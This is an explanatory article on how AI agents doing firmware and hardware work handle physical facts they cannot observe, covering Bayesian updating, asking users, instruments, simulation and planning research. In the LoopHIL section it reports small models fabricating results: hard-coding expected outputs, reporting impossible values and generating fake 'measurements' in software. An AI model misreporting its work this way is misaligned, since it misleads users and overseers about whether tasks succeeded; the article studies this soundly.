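# Asking the user about physical state that an AI agent cannot observe

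## What the agent cannot see and the user can

AI agents are programs built around a language model that read files, run commands and write code, checking the output of each step before taking the next. People now use them to write firmware (the software inside a device), find faults in hardware, and guide someone through a repair. For this work, the agent often needs a fact that it cannot get from any file, log or command, such as whether a light is on or which way a motor turns. A *hidden fact* is a fact about the physical state of a device or its surroundings that matters to the task and the agent does not know. Usually, someone is near the device and could find it out by looking.

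Espressif, the company that makes ESP32 microcontrollers, demonstrates the problem in its *AI agent coding for ESP-IDF workshop*, a July 2026 course on programming its boards with an AI agent. The student starts with a program that blinks an LED on the board every 500 milliseconds and logs ON and OFF as it does so, then deliberately breaks it by removing one line, the call to `led_strip_refresh`. The program still builds and copies to the chip without an error, and the log still alternates between ON and OFF, but the LED does not change.

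The LED on this board is addressable, which means it takes its colour from data that the chip sends it. Espressif's *API Reference* for the LED driver explains that setting a pixel changes a colour value in the chip's memory, and that a separate refresh call sends the value to the LED. Without the refresh, the program keeps updating the value in memory but never sends it to the LED. Checking the return codes of the remaining calls would not reveal the problem, because the call that sets the pixel succeeds even without a refresh.

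| Evidence | Working board | Board without the refresh call | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | succeeds | succeeds | agent |
| Flash | succeeds | succeeds | agent |
| Serial log | alternates ON and OFF | alternates ON and OFF | agent |
| LED | blinks | does not change | user |

Every row that the agent can fill in is the same for both boards, and reading more of the log only adds the kind of lines that both boards produce. In the lecture before the exercise, Espressif explains that a build shows that the code compiles, a flash shows that data reached the device, and an expected log message shows that the relevant code ran, but "none of these proves that an LED emitted light."

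The fault in this exercise is easier for the agent to find than many real faults because it is in the source code. An agent that inspects the LED component and the recent changes, as the student's prompt tells it to, can spot the missing call. But it has a reason to look there only because the student has told it that the LED is not changing. If the cause had been a dead LED or a cracked solder joint, the source code would also have been the same on both boards. The agent can't tell whether its repair worked either, since the build, the flash and the log look the same after it restores the call. So the workshop's last prompt has the agent ask the user to confirm what the LED is doing, and the assignment is complete only when the user does.

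Many faults don't require physical observation. For a compiler error or a crash, Espressif lists only text evidence (the first error message, the panic output, the decoded backtrace), which an agent can read. Espressif adds physical observation to the list when a peripheral, such as an LED or a sensor, behaves wrongly.

### Physical state, preferences and records

An agent may ask a user about preferences, records, or physical state, and these questions are easy to confuse because they look alike on the screen. "Should it blink once a second or twice?" is about a preference, which no instrument could determine. "Which version of the framework do you have?" is about a record, which the agent could have looked up with one command. "Is the LED blinking?" is about physical state. It has a factual answer, as the question about a record does, but the agent has no tool that can return it.

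Research on when agents should ask has mostly dealt with preferences and records. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 19,022 decision steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. In 89.1% of the steps, the agent could resolve the uncertainty from tools, policies, calculation or the conversation so far. In the other 10.9%, the uncertainty was about what the customer wanted. In 645 steps, the agent asked the customer for information it could have retrieved, such as an order detail.

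The system that Li and colleagues built follows the same division. If different readings of the user's goal would lead to different actions, it asks the user. If the goal is clear but the next action is not, it queries a verifier, which can read the state of the database and the company's policies. That seems right for an airline desk, but it fails for the LED. There the goal is clear and the open question is about the world, so the rule sends the agent back to its tools, in this case the log. The system has no way to handle a fact about the world that only the user can supply. The percentages also don't carry over to device work, because a retail database has no equivalent of the LED.

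Some physical state is only partly visible to the agent. One of Espressif's prompts tells the agent to detect the board's serial port, and to ask the user which port to use only if it finds none or more than one. The computer can list the ports, but the user may be the only one who knows which cable runs to which board.

### Reporting and supervising

Telling an agent whether an LED is lit is a different job from approving the agent's plan. In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Bhatt contrasts a clinician who exercises authority by signing off a treatment plan with one who checks for a fever at an agent's prompting and is then "functioning as a thermometer". The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also lists asking, approving, observing, intervening and auditing separately when it discusses what should trigger human involvement.

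The same person can make decisions and report observations within a minute. In the LED exercise, the student accepts the agent's diagnosis, lets it edit the code, and then reports on the LED. The agent should still treat the replies differently. "Go ahead" is a decision, and it settles the matter because the user has the right to decide. "It's blinking" is a *user report*, which is evidence about physical state, and the user can be wrong about that even with full authority over the project.

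Bhatt worries that reporting to the agent will crowd out supervising it, leaving people on call to answer questions while the agent stays in control. Each request takes time and attention and may give up some privacy. Bhatt argues that asking a person is nearly always the safest move for the agent, while nobody fully accounts for the burden on the person. The essay's scenarios include an insurer's agent that needs photographs of a damaged car and a diagnostic agent that sends a junior doctor to check a patient's legs for swelling. The essay does not measure how common such scenarios are.

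RentAHuman, a marketplace for this kind of errand, advertises that AI agents can hire people to inspect a storefront or document an event, and claims more than 787,000 profiles. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 task listings collected on 31 May 2026, almost all of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% involved action in the physical world and 37.1% included a request for a photograph as proof, which suggests real demand for people on the spot. But there is little evidence that agents are doing the hiring. Only 72 listings had a label linking the requester to an agent or bot, those 72 came from just 20 displayed names, and the labels are unverified.

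### State, observation and belief

Decision theory has terms for acting when an agent cannot see the state of the world directly. The *state* is the actual situation, such as whether an LED is blinking. An *observation* is information that reaches the agent, such as a log line or a typed reply. The agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible states. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) describes a model that connects these terms, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step the agent acts, the state may change as a result, and the agent collects a reward that depends on the state and the action. It then receives an observation that depends on the new state, usually with some noise. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action given the current belief. The definition doesn't require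 observations to come from an electronic sensor, so a sentence from the user counts as one.

Bayes' rule turns each observation into a new belief. When the action leaves the state as it was, the rule is

b′(s) = P(o | s) · b(s) / Σ P(o | s″) · b(s″)

where b(s) is the old probability of state s, P(o | s) is the chance of seeing observation o if s is the true state, and the sum runs over all the possible states s″.

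Suppose that after an edit the agent assigns probability 0.7 to "the LED blinks" and 0.3 to "the LED is dark". It then reads the log, which alternates between ON and OFF. The log is certain to do this in either case, so the probability of blinking stays at 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7, and a hundred more log lines would not change it. The user then looks at the board and reports that the LED is dark. If such reports are right 95% of the time, the probability of blinking falls to (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95), or about 0.11. If the user had reported that it was blinking, the probability would have risen to about 0.98.

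The log cannot distinguish the two states in question, because both produce the same one. But a log that stopped or showed a crash would be strong evidence that the board was not working, because a working board rarely produces such a log.

A POMDP goes beyond Bayes' rule by treating observation as an action that reduces the agent's reward. In the textbook example, which Lauri and colleagues also use, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Finding the treasure earns 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Opening a door at once is worth −45 on average. After one listen, opening the more promising door is still worth −6.5. After two listens that agree, the probability of having the right door reaches 0.97 and opening it is worth about +6.7, or +4.7 after subtracting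 the two points lost by listening. Asking someone to look at the LED corresponds to listening. Rereading the log corresponds to listening with accuracy 0.5, which loses a point and leaves the agent's belief unchanged.

### The user as the agent's hands

The agent often depends on the user to act as well as to see, because many observations begin with someone pressing a button, pulling a plug or holding a probe against a contact. In *Teaching an AI Agent to Talk to a Light Bulb*, DeCarlo describes using the agent Claude to read logs and change code so that some Sengled smart bulbs would work with a server in his home after the manufacturer's cloud service had stopped working. A bulb's flashing showed whether pairing had succeeded, since a rapid flash for a minute followed by a steady light meant something different from an endless slow flash. DeCarlo writes that the agent kept asking for the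 blink pattern and that he kept forgetting to supply it. Resetting a bulb meant switching its power five times at two-second intervals. The fix was about 120 lines of Python in one file, and he roughly estimates that about 80% of the elapsed time went on walking around with a bulb and a screwdriver.

An action taken to observe something can also change it. Cutting the power to a faulty device, for example, may clear the fault and erase the evidence of it. An ordinary POMDP can model this by treating "ask the user to cut the power" as one of the agent's actions, but it doesn't represent the user's own plans and observations. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational agents, therefore models technical support as a decentralized POMDP, in which the agent and a simulated user can each send messages, use tools and receive observations.

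In *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI*, Frederiksen (2026) tested the arrangement with twenty participants. A talking robot face guided them through a repair on a wooden box with ten numbered wires, a lamp and a coloured sticker. The robot had to learn the sticker's colour from the participant because it determined the wiring. Blue meant connecting wire 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, while green meant connecting 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The participant made the connections and reported whether the lamp had come on. Nineteen of the twenty finished. Conversations averaged 19.7 turns against an ideal of 9, but the number varied widely, and some of the extra turns were small talk. An earlier on-screen version of the task averaged 11.4 turns. Frederiksen suspects that handling real wires required more clarification, but the difference was not statistically significant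 with so few participants.

### Ask, observe, design around, or assume

An agent that lacks a hidden fact can do more than ask for it. For example, some addressable LEDs expect colour data in the order green, red, blue and others in the order red, green, blue, and the driver has a setting for this. An agent that does not know the order can light the LED in pure red and ask the user what colour they see. It can try to find out another way, such as by looking up the part number in the board's documentation or reading a colour sensor. It can also *design around* the fact by building something that works either way. If the LED only has to show that the device is on, the agent can make it white, which looks the same in either order because it uses equal amounts of all three colours. Or the agent can assume the more common order.

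Agents that assume an answer differ in what they tell the user. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that proceed with *flagged assumptions*, telling the user they are guessing, from agents that treat the guess as established. It also separates asking and waiting for the answer from asking while continuing to work, which can suit a device when a wrong guess is easy to undo. In the LED exercise, an agent would be making an unflagged assumption if it read the alternating log and announced that the LED now blinks. That announcement would be an *unsupported claim*, a report of success that no observation of the device supports.

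Whether a question is worth asking depends first on whether the agent could have found the answer itself. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) give a simulated robot arm three options after a failure: act on its own diagnosis, consult another of its sensors, or ask a person. When an object slipped from the gripper because of a weak grip, a heavy load or a slippery surface, the best image classifier identified the cause about 55% of the time. A classifier that used the robot's force measurements did so 99% of the time. A robot with only camera images would have had good reason to ask a person, even though the force measurements already recorded at its wrist could have identified the cause.

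## Checking whether the agent can observe the fact itself

Before it asks the user about a device, an agent should check whether it can get the fact some other way. It can try four things, in rough order of effort:

1. Search the files and records, including source code, wiring notes, datasheets and the earlier conversation.
2. Read the device through its interface, which may offer sensor values, register contents and logs.
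3. Run a harmless test whose result depends on the fact.
4. Consider adding an instrument, such as a camera or a probe on a pin.

A file search takes seconds and disturbs nothing, but someone usually has to buy and attach a new instrument. If the agent would need one to observe the fact, asking the user may be cheaper.

### Files and records

Some physical facts are already written down. For example, a board's schematic shows which pin drives an LED. Anthropic designed its Model Hardware Standard, a common format for connecting agents to laboratory instruments and other devices, partly to get more of these facts into files. Each device's driver has tags for facts that its code does not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm, which an agent needs to know to move the arm safely. Users can fill in the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their setup. The driver then generates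 a reference file, so later agents don't have to ask the same questions unless the hardware changes.

A datasheet describes the part that should be on the board. In *EmbedGym*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built simulated circuit boards on which agents can run and debug firmware, then compared some of the results with real boards. One task used a compass chip whose datasheet says it holds its output until the program has read all three axes. Firmware that never read the third axis froze in the simulator but appeared to work on the real board, because that board carried a compatible clone that did not hold its output. So an agent that relies on a datasheet also needs to know which chip is on the board, and sometimes only the user can check that.

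Documents can also leave a fact undetermined. In *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested firmware on real boards, and one task failed because of a rotary encoder, a knob that reports which way someone turns it. Encoder models differ in which direction they report as clockwise, so no task description could specify code that is right for all of them. But an agent can easily determine the direction for a particular knob by reading the count while someone turns it clockwise.

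### Reading and testing the device

A test is useful when the possible states would produce different results. *Interactive Planning Using Large Language Models for Partially Observable Robotic Tasks* (Sun, Jha et al., 2024) describes a robot that has to throw away the empty one of two cups. The cups' positions don't show which is empty, so the robot lifts them and reads its force sensor. A full cup weighs more than an empty one, and lifting a cup does no damage.

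Tests can also reveal faults in the agent's own equipment. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, simulated a robot arm that always stopped a fixed distance from where the agent sent it. Their system, InfoSeeker, prompts a language model to run diagnostic trials before planning, such as sending the arm to several places and comparing where it was sent with where it went. With Gemini Flash 2.0, InfoSeeker succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 6% for the best earlier method. With GPT-4o, success rose only from 12% to 22%. The gain therefore depended heavily on the model, and both of these models are now old.

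Testing firmware often means changing what a sensor measures. In one EmbedGym task, the firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and visible light and print both readings. The agent set a wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the log showed an ultraviolet reading of zero. Working firmware would also print zero indoors, where there is hardly any ultraviolet light. The agent found the bug when it set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the log still showed zero.

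Zhao and colleagues measured how much this kind of access helps by giving eight models 598 tasks at three levels:

| What the agent could do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compile the firmware | 79.9% |
| Also run it and read the serial log | 80.8% |
| Also change inputs and inspect the parts | 89.1% |

When the log was added, 7.1% of the tasks went from failing to passing and 6.1% went from passing to failing. Zhao and colleagues blame logs from idle sensors, which can look normal when the firmware is wrong and can also mislead agents when it is right. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because the agents started afresh at each level. Changing the inputs helped most with analogue sensors. Of the analogue tasks that agents failed with only a compiler, they passed 29% when they could read the log and 83% when they could also change the inputs. For network tasks the figures were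 21% and 27%. The gap is smaller because a network exchange already writes diagnostic messages to the log.

Even at the highest level of access, agents still failed 501 runs for reasons other than a faulty test setup. In 43.1% of these, the agent overlooked a bug visible in its own simulator output. In another 34.9%, it tested only normal inputs and missed the case that failed. Asking the user would be the wrong remedy for either problem, because the agent already had the fact or could have found it with one more test.

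*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) also found that some models are much better at repairing firmware than at checking it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 4 of 15 runs when it had to rely on its own checks and could submit only once, and 10 of 15 when it received detailed feedback from the hidden tests and could resubmit.

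Some tests can cause damage. For example, an agent that runs a motor to see which way it turns may drive a mechanism into its end stop. If the agent can't rule that out, it should ask the user first, even though it could have found the answer alone.

### What a simulated board leaves out

Simulation is attractive because testing on real boards takes a lot of human time. Li, Cheng and colleagues needed about 100 hours to check the firmware in their study. Simulators can also be accurate. When Zhao and colleagues ran 60 programs on both simulated and real boards, the results agreed for 59, and the only mismatch was caused by a clone compass chip.

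But people had wired those real boards for the comparison, following the intended circuit. A simulator represents the circuit as designed, while a user's board may have a loose wire or a dead LED. If the firmware works in simulation and fails on the user's board, the agent can infer that the fault is probably in the wiring or a part, but running the simulation again won't show which.

Simulators also simplify the hardware. García-Carrasco and colleagues pass sensor readings and control signals between the firmware and the simulated machinery as messages over a serial link, which leaves out the electrical details of a particular board. They say that simulation does not replace validation on a real device. Li, Cheng and colleagues found that a clock module made for 5 volts caused instability on a 3.3-volt board. A serial-link simulation would miss this kind of fault, which no change to the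 firmware could fix.

### When two states give the same readings

Suppose an agent is trying to decide between two physical states, s₁ and s₂. The fact that separates them is truly hidden from the agent if, for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ open to it, every sequence of readings o₁, …, oₙ is equally likely in both states:

P(o₁, …, oₙ | s₁, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(o₁, …, oₙ | s₂, a₁, …, aₙ)

Such readings leave the agent's belief unchanged, as the serial log did in the LED exercise. The definition covers sequences of actions because one reading may not be enough, as when two cups look the same and the robot has to lift them to tell them apart.

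An agent can list the states it considers possible and predict what it would observe after each action in each state. If the predictions for some safe action differ between states, the agent should take that action before asking anyone. If they never differ, it needs another source of information, which may be the user. Whether the agent can observe the fact itself depends on its equipment. For example, a working LED and a dead one produce the same log, but a meter on the LED's supply could distinguish them because a lit LED draws more current.

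*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents operating a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images a surface by moving a sharp metal tip across it and measuring the current between the two. Image quality depends on how the atoms are arranged at the end of the tip. The agent cannot see this arrangement and has to work from the images, the current and the instrument's settings. It can reshape the tip with voltage pulses, but the result is unpredictable. In one run, a pulse made the tip worse, and a second pulse of the same voltage and length sharpened it.

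Agents using two frontier models prepared tips good enough to show the atomic lattice, with no human help after the starting prompt. They had more trouble with problems that nobody had told them about. In one test, the operator bent a tip on purpose and loaded it into the microscope. The agent first reported success, but the operator rejected the result. The agent later noticed spikes in the current over a completely smooth area, guessed that the tip had a second point, and stopped after trying every procedure it had. The operator took over and couldn't get a full image of the lattice either. Cheng and colleagues therefore do not claim that the readings were enough to identify the bend, which is clearly visible in a photograph of the tip taken through an optical microscope.

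Another agent, working with a straight tip, spent 222 minutes failing to find a clean patch of the sample and then suggested replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which had to be done by hand. The agent finished 29 minutes later after only one mild adjustment to the tip, so the tip may already have been nearly good enough. A poor tip and a dirty surface can both spoil an image, and the agent couldn't tell which was the cause without a clean surface, which it had no way to reach.

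The third problem was a jam in the motor that moves the tip across the sample. The agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the glue around it, and commanded longer moves. It later recognised that the number of commanded steps did not show how far the motor had moved. The operator told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage, a control that the agent was not allowed to use. Even then, three commands of 2,000 steps each moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. Cheng and colleagues worked out this distance afterwards by comparing defects in images from before and after the moves. The agent did not make this comparison, but it had received images from the same scans, so by the definition above the jam was not truly hidden.

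The jam also exposes a weakness: the procedure only lets an agent compare the states on its list. This agent's list didn't include "the motor is jammed", so it explained the readings with something it had learned about in training. Anthropic reports a similar case from the biotechnology company Genentech, where researchers had to guide the model Claude to see that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors. When none of the agent's explanations fits the readings well, asking the person at the device a broad question may be more useful than running another test.

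An agent can also fail when it knows the fact. When told about the jam in the starting prompt, Claude Opus 5 made shorter moves, checked each one and succeeded. GPT-5.4-mini got the same prompt but kept commanding moves of up to 3,000 steps and failed.

### Adding an instrument

Cheng and colleagues point out that a better software interface cannot expose a measurement that the instrument doesn't make, and that some gaps require more sensors. In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this for radio links, which can fail without any one device detecting the problem. For example, if a timer in the sender is off by half a percent, the sender's firmware compiles and runs without error, but the receiver rejects the packets. Normally an engineer finds the fault with instruments and tells the developer what to fix.

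LoopHIL is a harness, software that connects a model to its tools. It lets an agent control several radio devices and read instruments such as a spectrum analyser, which shows the frequencies present in a signal. The agent receives measured features, such as the frequency of a carrier wave, instead of long lists of raw samples. LoopHIL also runs a fixed series of checks using its own measurements, stops at the first failure and identifies the device at fault. It includes expert notes and limits on transmission power.

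Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted four tasks, once with LoopHIL and once without. The two hardest tasks used a tag that sends data by changing how it reflects a radio wave from another transmitter, instead of producing its own.

| Task | Baseline | LoopHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit a plain carrier wave | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send packets and decode them | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send packets from a reflecting tag | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
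| Have a commercial receiver accept the tag's packets | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All tasks | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |

The comparison tests the whole LoopHIL harness and doesn't show how much an agent gains from hardware access alone, although Shah and colleagues present the result as the effect of putting hardware in the loop. The baseline agents also had the hardware attached, along with ordinary tools for running commands and editing files, but they lacked LoopHIL's own tools, checks and notes. On the hardest task, where completion rose from 17% to 83%, the harness also saved the agent from configuring the commercial receiver from scratch, which is different from helping it observe more.

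Each model ran each task once per condition, so a single lucky run changes a task's score by 17 percentage points. Still, LoopHIL turned six failures into successes and never failed a task that the same model had completed without it.

Shah and colleagues then connected the tag to a logic analyser, which records the voltage on a pin over time, and repeated the third task. The number of completed runs rose from four to five with LoopHIL but fell from three to two in the baseline, where only two agents captured anything with the analyser. One baseline agent saw that the tag's processor was not running and blamed the wiring.

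Instruments can also fail to detect a difference that affects the task. LoopHIL's checks used a radio receiver that tolerates more timing error than the commercial one, so a link could pass the checks and still fail the task. This became a problem when Shah and colleagues asked agents to reduce the tag's power use once the hardest task worked. Some of the agents' changes shifted the tag's timing, and the extra work also used up time. The number of runs completed with LoopHIL fell from five to one.

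Some agents invented results even though they had the hardware. In the main comparison, the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, made an unsupported claim in seven of their eight baseline runs. They hard-coded the expected result, reported values that no measurement could produce, or generated a "measurement" in software. The other models made no unsupported claims. With LoopHIL, the small models made four and the others again made none.

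Shah and colleagues caught these claims by decoding each agent's recording with their own software, confirming that the radio had made it, and comparing the agent's log of received packets with the receiver's output. A grader that relied on the reported numbers would have counted all eleven as successes. Such checks need a recording, and there is none when the only evidence is what the user sees.

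### Choosing between the user and the tools

An agent could also learn when to use its tools and when to ask. The system that Li and colleagues built for this, which sends questions about the goal to the user and other questions to a verifier, is called PROUR. At each step a language model makes five guesses at what the user wants. For each guess k, it works out a probability distribution pₖ over possible next actions. PROUR then measures uncertainty with entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. If p̄ is the average of the five distributions, the two kinds of uncertainty are:

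uncertainty about the goal = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)

uncertainty about the world = average of H(pₖ)

Suppose a user asks for an LED to blink more slowly. If half the agent's guesses about the goal make it certain to choose one blink per second, and the other half make it certain to choose one every two seconds, each distribution has zero entropy but their average has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. All the uncertainty is about the goal. Now suppose the agent has edited the code for an LED that wasn't lighting up, and it gives equal probability to reporting success and to debugging further, whatever it guesses about the goal. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.69 and so does their average, so all the uncertainty is about the world.

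PROUR asks the user if uncertainty about the goal is above 0.25. Otherwise, if uncertainty about the world is above 0.20, it queries the verifier, another language model. If neither exceeds its threshold, the agent acts. Li and colleagues chose these thresholds using 240 labelled retail decisions, and they had to choose new ones when they changed the underlying model.

They also trained a small model to write the questions. Its reward is

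R = ℓ(Y | history, question, answer) − ℓ(Y | history)

where ℓ is the average log probability per token that the small model gives to a target text Y. The target is the user's true goal when the question goes to the user, and the correct next action when it goes to the verifier. A question therefore earns a reward if its answer makes the target easier to predict. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.7 during training, which corresponds to making each token of the target about twice as likely.

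On retail and airline tasks, PROUR succeeded 28.17% of the time, compared with 17.40% for the same agent without it and 23.60% for the best earlier method. It also took fewer steps. Success fell to 25.15% without the verifier and to 22.85% without questions to the user. The trained question writer did about as well as a much larger untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reached 28.80% in the same role.

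This routing fails for the dark LED because only the user can see it. The verifier must reply "insufficient evidence" if it cannot find a grounded answer. That reply changes neither kind of uncertainty, so the rule selects the verifier again, and the instructions for writing verifier queries forbid asking the user. The verifier also cannot run tests such as lifting a cup or running a motor, because it can use only tools that change nothing.

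The agent can get around this because replying to the user counts as an ordinary action. If it is already confident that it should ask about the LED, its uncertainty is low and PROUR allows it to ask, but it has then worked out whom to ask without the rule's help.

The instructions for labelling the 240 retail decisions also assign every missing fact to the tools. They label a request for the customer's email address as a tool decision, even if only the customer can supply the address.

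Li and colleagues tested PROUR on a set of telecom support tasks, where it succeeded 27.2% of the time, compared with 13.7% for the agent alone. These tasks were the closest they came to testing it on a physical device. They do not report how many failures involved something only the user could see.

A better rule would have the agent try its tools first and ask the user when the tools cannot distinguish the remaining possibilities. The reward could stay the same, because learning that the LED is dark makes "debug further" easier to predict, whether the agent learns it from the user or from a sensor.

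## Designing around the unknown fact instead of asking

An agent whose tools can't reveal a fact may still be able to avoid asking about it. Suppose a user wants firmware for a home-made greenhouse controller. The board has a status LED, a motor that opens a roof vent, and a relay (a switch that the chip operates) for a heater. There is no wiring diagram, and the agent doesn't know four things:

1. Does the LED light when its pin is at the high voltage or the low one?
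2. Does the relay turn the heater on when its pin is high or low?
3. Does the vent open when the motor runs forwards or backwards?
4. Does the board have a display?

The first two questions are about polarity. Zhao and colleagues list inverted polarity as a common reason firmware compiles but fails on a real board.

### Ways to proceed without an answer

Sometimes one design works in every case. If the LED only has to show that the firmware is running, the agent can make it blink with equal time on and off, which looks the same whether a high or low voltage lights it. The agent then can't use a steady light as a signal, because the same code would keep the LED off on one kind of board. The design fails only if the agent missed a possibility, such as the LED being on a different pin, and the user then sees that the LED never lights.

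The firmware can also detect some facts each time it starts. To check for a display, it can send the display's address over the I2C bus, a pair of wires that several chips share, and wait for a reply. This takes a little code and start-up time, and the agent has to know what to look for. The Linux kernel documentation's *How to instantiate I2C devices* explains that the hardware does not enumerate I2C devices as it does USB devices, so software must know which ones are present and at what addresses. A display with a loose wire gives no reply, just like a missing one, so the firmware carries on without it and the fault can be hard to notice. A reply can also mislead, because different I2C chips can share an address and the reply may come from another chip.

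A "reverse vent motor" setting leaves the choice to the user, and the same firmware works on either kind of board once someone has set it correctly. This suits an installer with several greenhouses. With a single board, the user still has to answer the question about the motor, but now has to find it in a menu without an agent to explain it. Until the option is set correctly, the vent closes when it should open, which the user may take for a bug. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) classifies configuration options that add unneeded flexibility as overengineering.

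A conservative default is the choice that does the least harm if it is wrong. The firmware could limit the motor to short, slow movements, so running it the wrong way is less likely to strain the mechanism. But the vent then opens slowly on every board, and the user may never learn that it could open faster. Some facts have no safe default. For example, holding the relay's pin low keeps the heater off with one kind of board but turns it on with the other.

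In a reversible trial, the agent tries one possibility and arranges for the change to undo itself. Netplan, a tool for configuring networks on Linux, has a `try` command that applies a new configuration and restores the old one unless the user confirms in time. If the new configuration cuts off a remote administrator, they can't confirm it, so Netplan restores the old one.

Firmware updates can work the same way. Espressif's *Over The Air Updates (OTA)* describes a rollback mode in which a new version must mark itself as valid, and if the device resets before then, it returns to the previous version. Espressif now turns rollback on by default for new projects, with automatic confirmation at start-up. This helps when firmware crashes before confirming itself, but firmware with the wrong heater polarity would start normally and confirm itself. If the device can't detect the mistake, the user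 has to do the confirming, so the trial still amounts to asking the user, with a safe default if nobody replies. Rollback also restores only the firmware, not any seedlings killed by overheating during the trial.

Finally, the agent can guess and tell the user what it guessed. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) examined 180 programs that language models had written from ambiguous requests. Every program contained at least two choices that the request had left open, with an average of 3.8. Wu calls code "working-but-wrong" when it passes its tests but doesn't do what the developer intended. The AssumptionMiner system lists the assumptions next to the code, and when the developer changes an assumption, the system rewrites only the parts that depend on it.

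Flagging an assumption takes none of the user's time before the first version appears, and it works well when a wrong guess is obvious and harmless, as with the LED. It works badly for the heater if the user switches the board on before reading the list of assumptions. The list may also be incomplete. The best open model setup that Wu tried scored 0.66 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both missed and false assumptions, in a strict test of whether it had identified the right design decisions. None of Wu's six categories of assumption, which include input validation and security, covers the wiring of a device. An error also becomes more likely with each added guess. If each of the four guesses about the greenhouse board has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, about 41%.

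### Conformant and contingent plans

Researchers in automated planning, who study how a program can find actions that lead to a goal, have formal versions of these choices. A *conformant plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines it as a sequence that would be an ordinary plan for each starting state taken separately. If S₀ is the set of possible starting states and G the set of goal states, a plan π is conformant when

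result(π, s) ∈ G for every s in S₀

where result(π, s) is the state that π leads to from s. The plan includes no observations, so it can't adapt to the state it started in. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) also requires every action to be permissible in every state in which the plan might carry it out. Its example of a violation is starting to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off.

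A *contingent plan* can branch on what the agent observes. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) describes contingent planning as conformant planning plus a model of the sensors. Contingent planning is close to a POMDP, except that the agent keeps a set of possible states instead of giving each a probability. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) represents a contingent plan as a tree, with actions at the nodes and observations on the branches. Complete trees can be impractically large, so its method plans as observations come in. An agent that asks a user can likewise wait for the reply before planning its next steps, instead of planning for every possible reply.

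The evenly blinking LED is a conformant design. Detecting the display is a contingent design in which the firmware makes the observation. A setting is also contingent, but the user makes the observation after delivery.

Whether a conformant plan exists depends on the available actions. In one example from *Answer Set Planning* (2022), the agent must disarm a bomb by dunking it in a toilet that may be clogged. Flushing clears any clog, so flushing and then dunking works either way. Firmware does something similar when it resets a sensor at start-up so that earlier settings don't matter.

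*Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) gives a small example with no conformant plan. A security robot must make sure that a window is locked. It knows that the window is shut, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock switches it between locked and unlocked.

| Plan | If the window starts unlocked | If it starts locked |
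|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | unlocked | locked |
| Flip once | locked | unlocked |
| Flip twice | unlocked | locked |

The two starting states lead to opposite results however many times the robot flips the lock. Its other actions are pushing the window up, which it can do only if the window is unlocked, and pushing it down, which it can do only if the window is open, so neither is permissible in both states. The robot can solve the problem with one observation, by checking the lock and flipping it only if the window is unlocked.

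If a heater has a single button that switches it on and off, and an agent can press the button but can't tell whether the heater is on, no number of presses guarantees that it ends up off. Someone who can see the heater could tell the agent its state. A separate "off" button would also solve the problem, because pressing it leaves the heater off whichever state it started in. Before asking the user, an agent should therefore look for an action that puts the device in a known state regardless of its starting state.

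### Sixteen configurations or four questions

The four unknown yes-or-no facts about the greenhouse board allow 2⁴ = 16 configurations. An agent that designs around them must write firmware that handles all 16 correctly, while an agent that asks needs at most four questions. If the agent can detect the display by running a short test program on the board, 8 configurations and three questions remain. Each additional unknown fact would add one question and double the number of configurations.

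Supporting 16 configurations doesn't always take 16 tests. If the four parts never affect each other, two tests are enough to run every branch once, as long as the second reverses all four facts. But the parts may well affect each other. For example, the motor could draw so much current when it starts that the supply voltage dips and the display resets. Five well-chosen tests cover every combination of any two facts, and only a fault that depends on all four facts requires all 16.

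The larger difficulty is that the user has only one board, so the code can be run on only one of the 16 configurations. The agent can compile the code for the other 15, but compiling is weak evidence that the code works. When the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study had only a compiler, about a fifth of the firmware that compiled failed when it ran.

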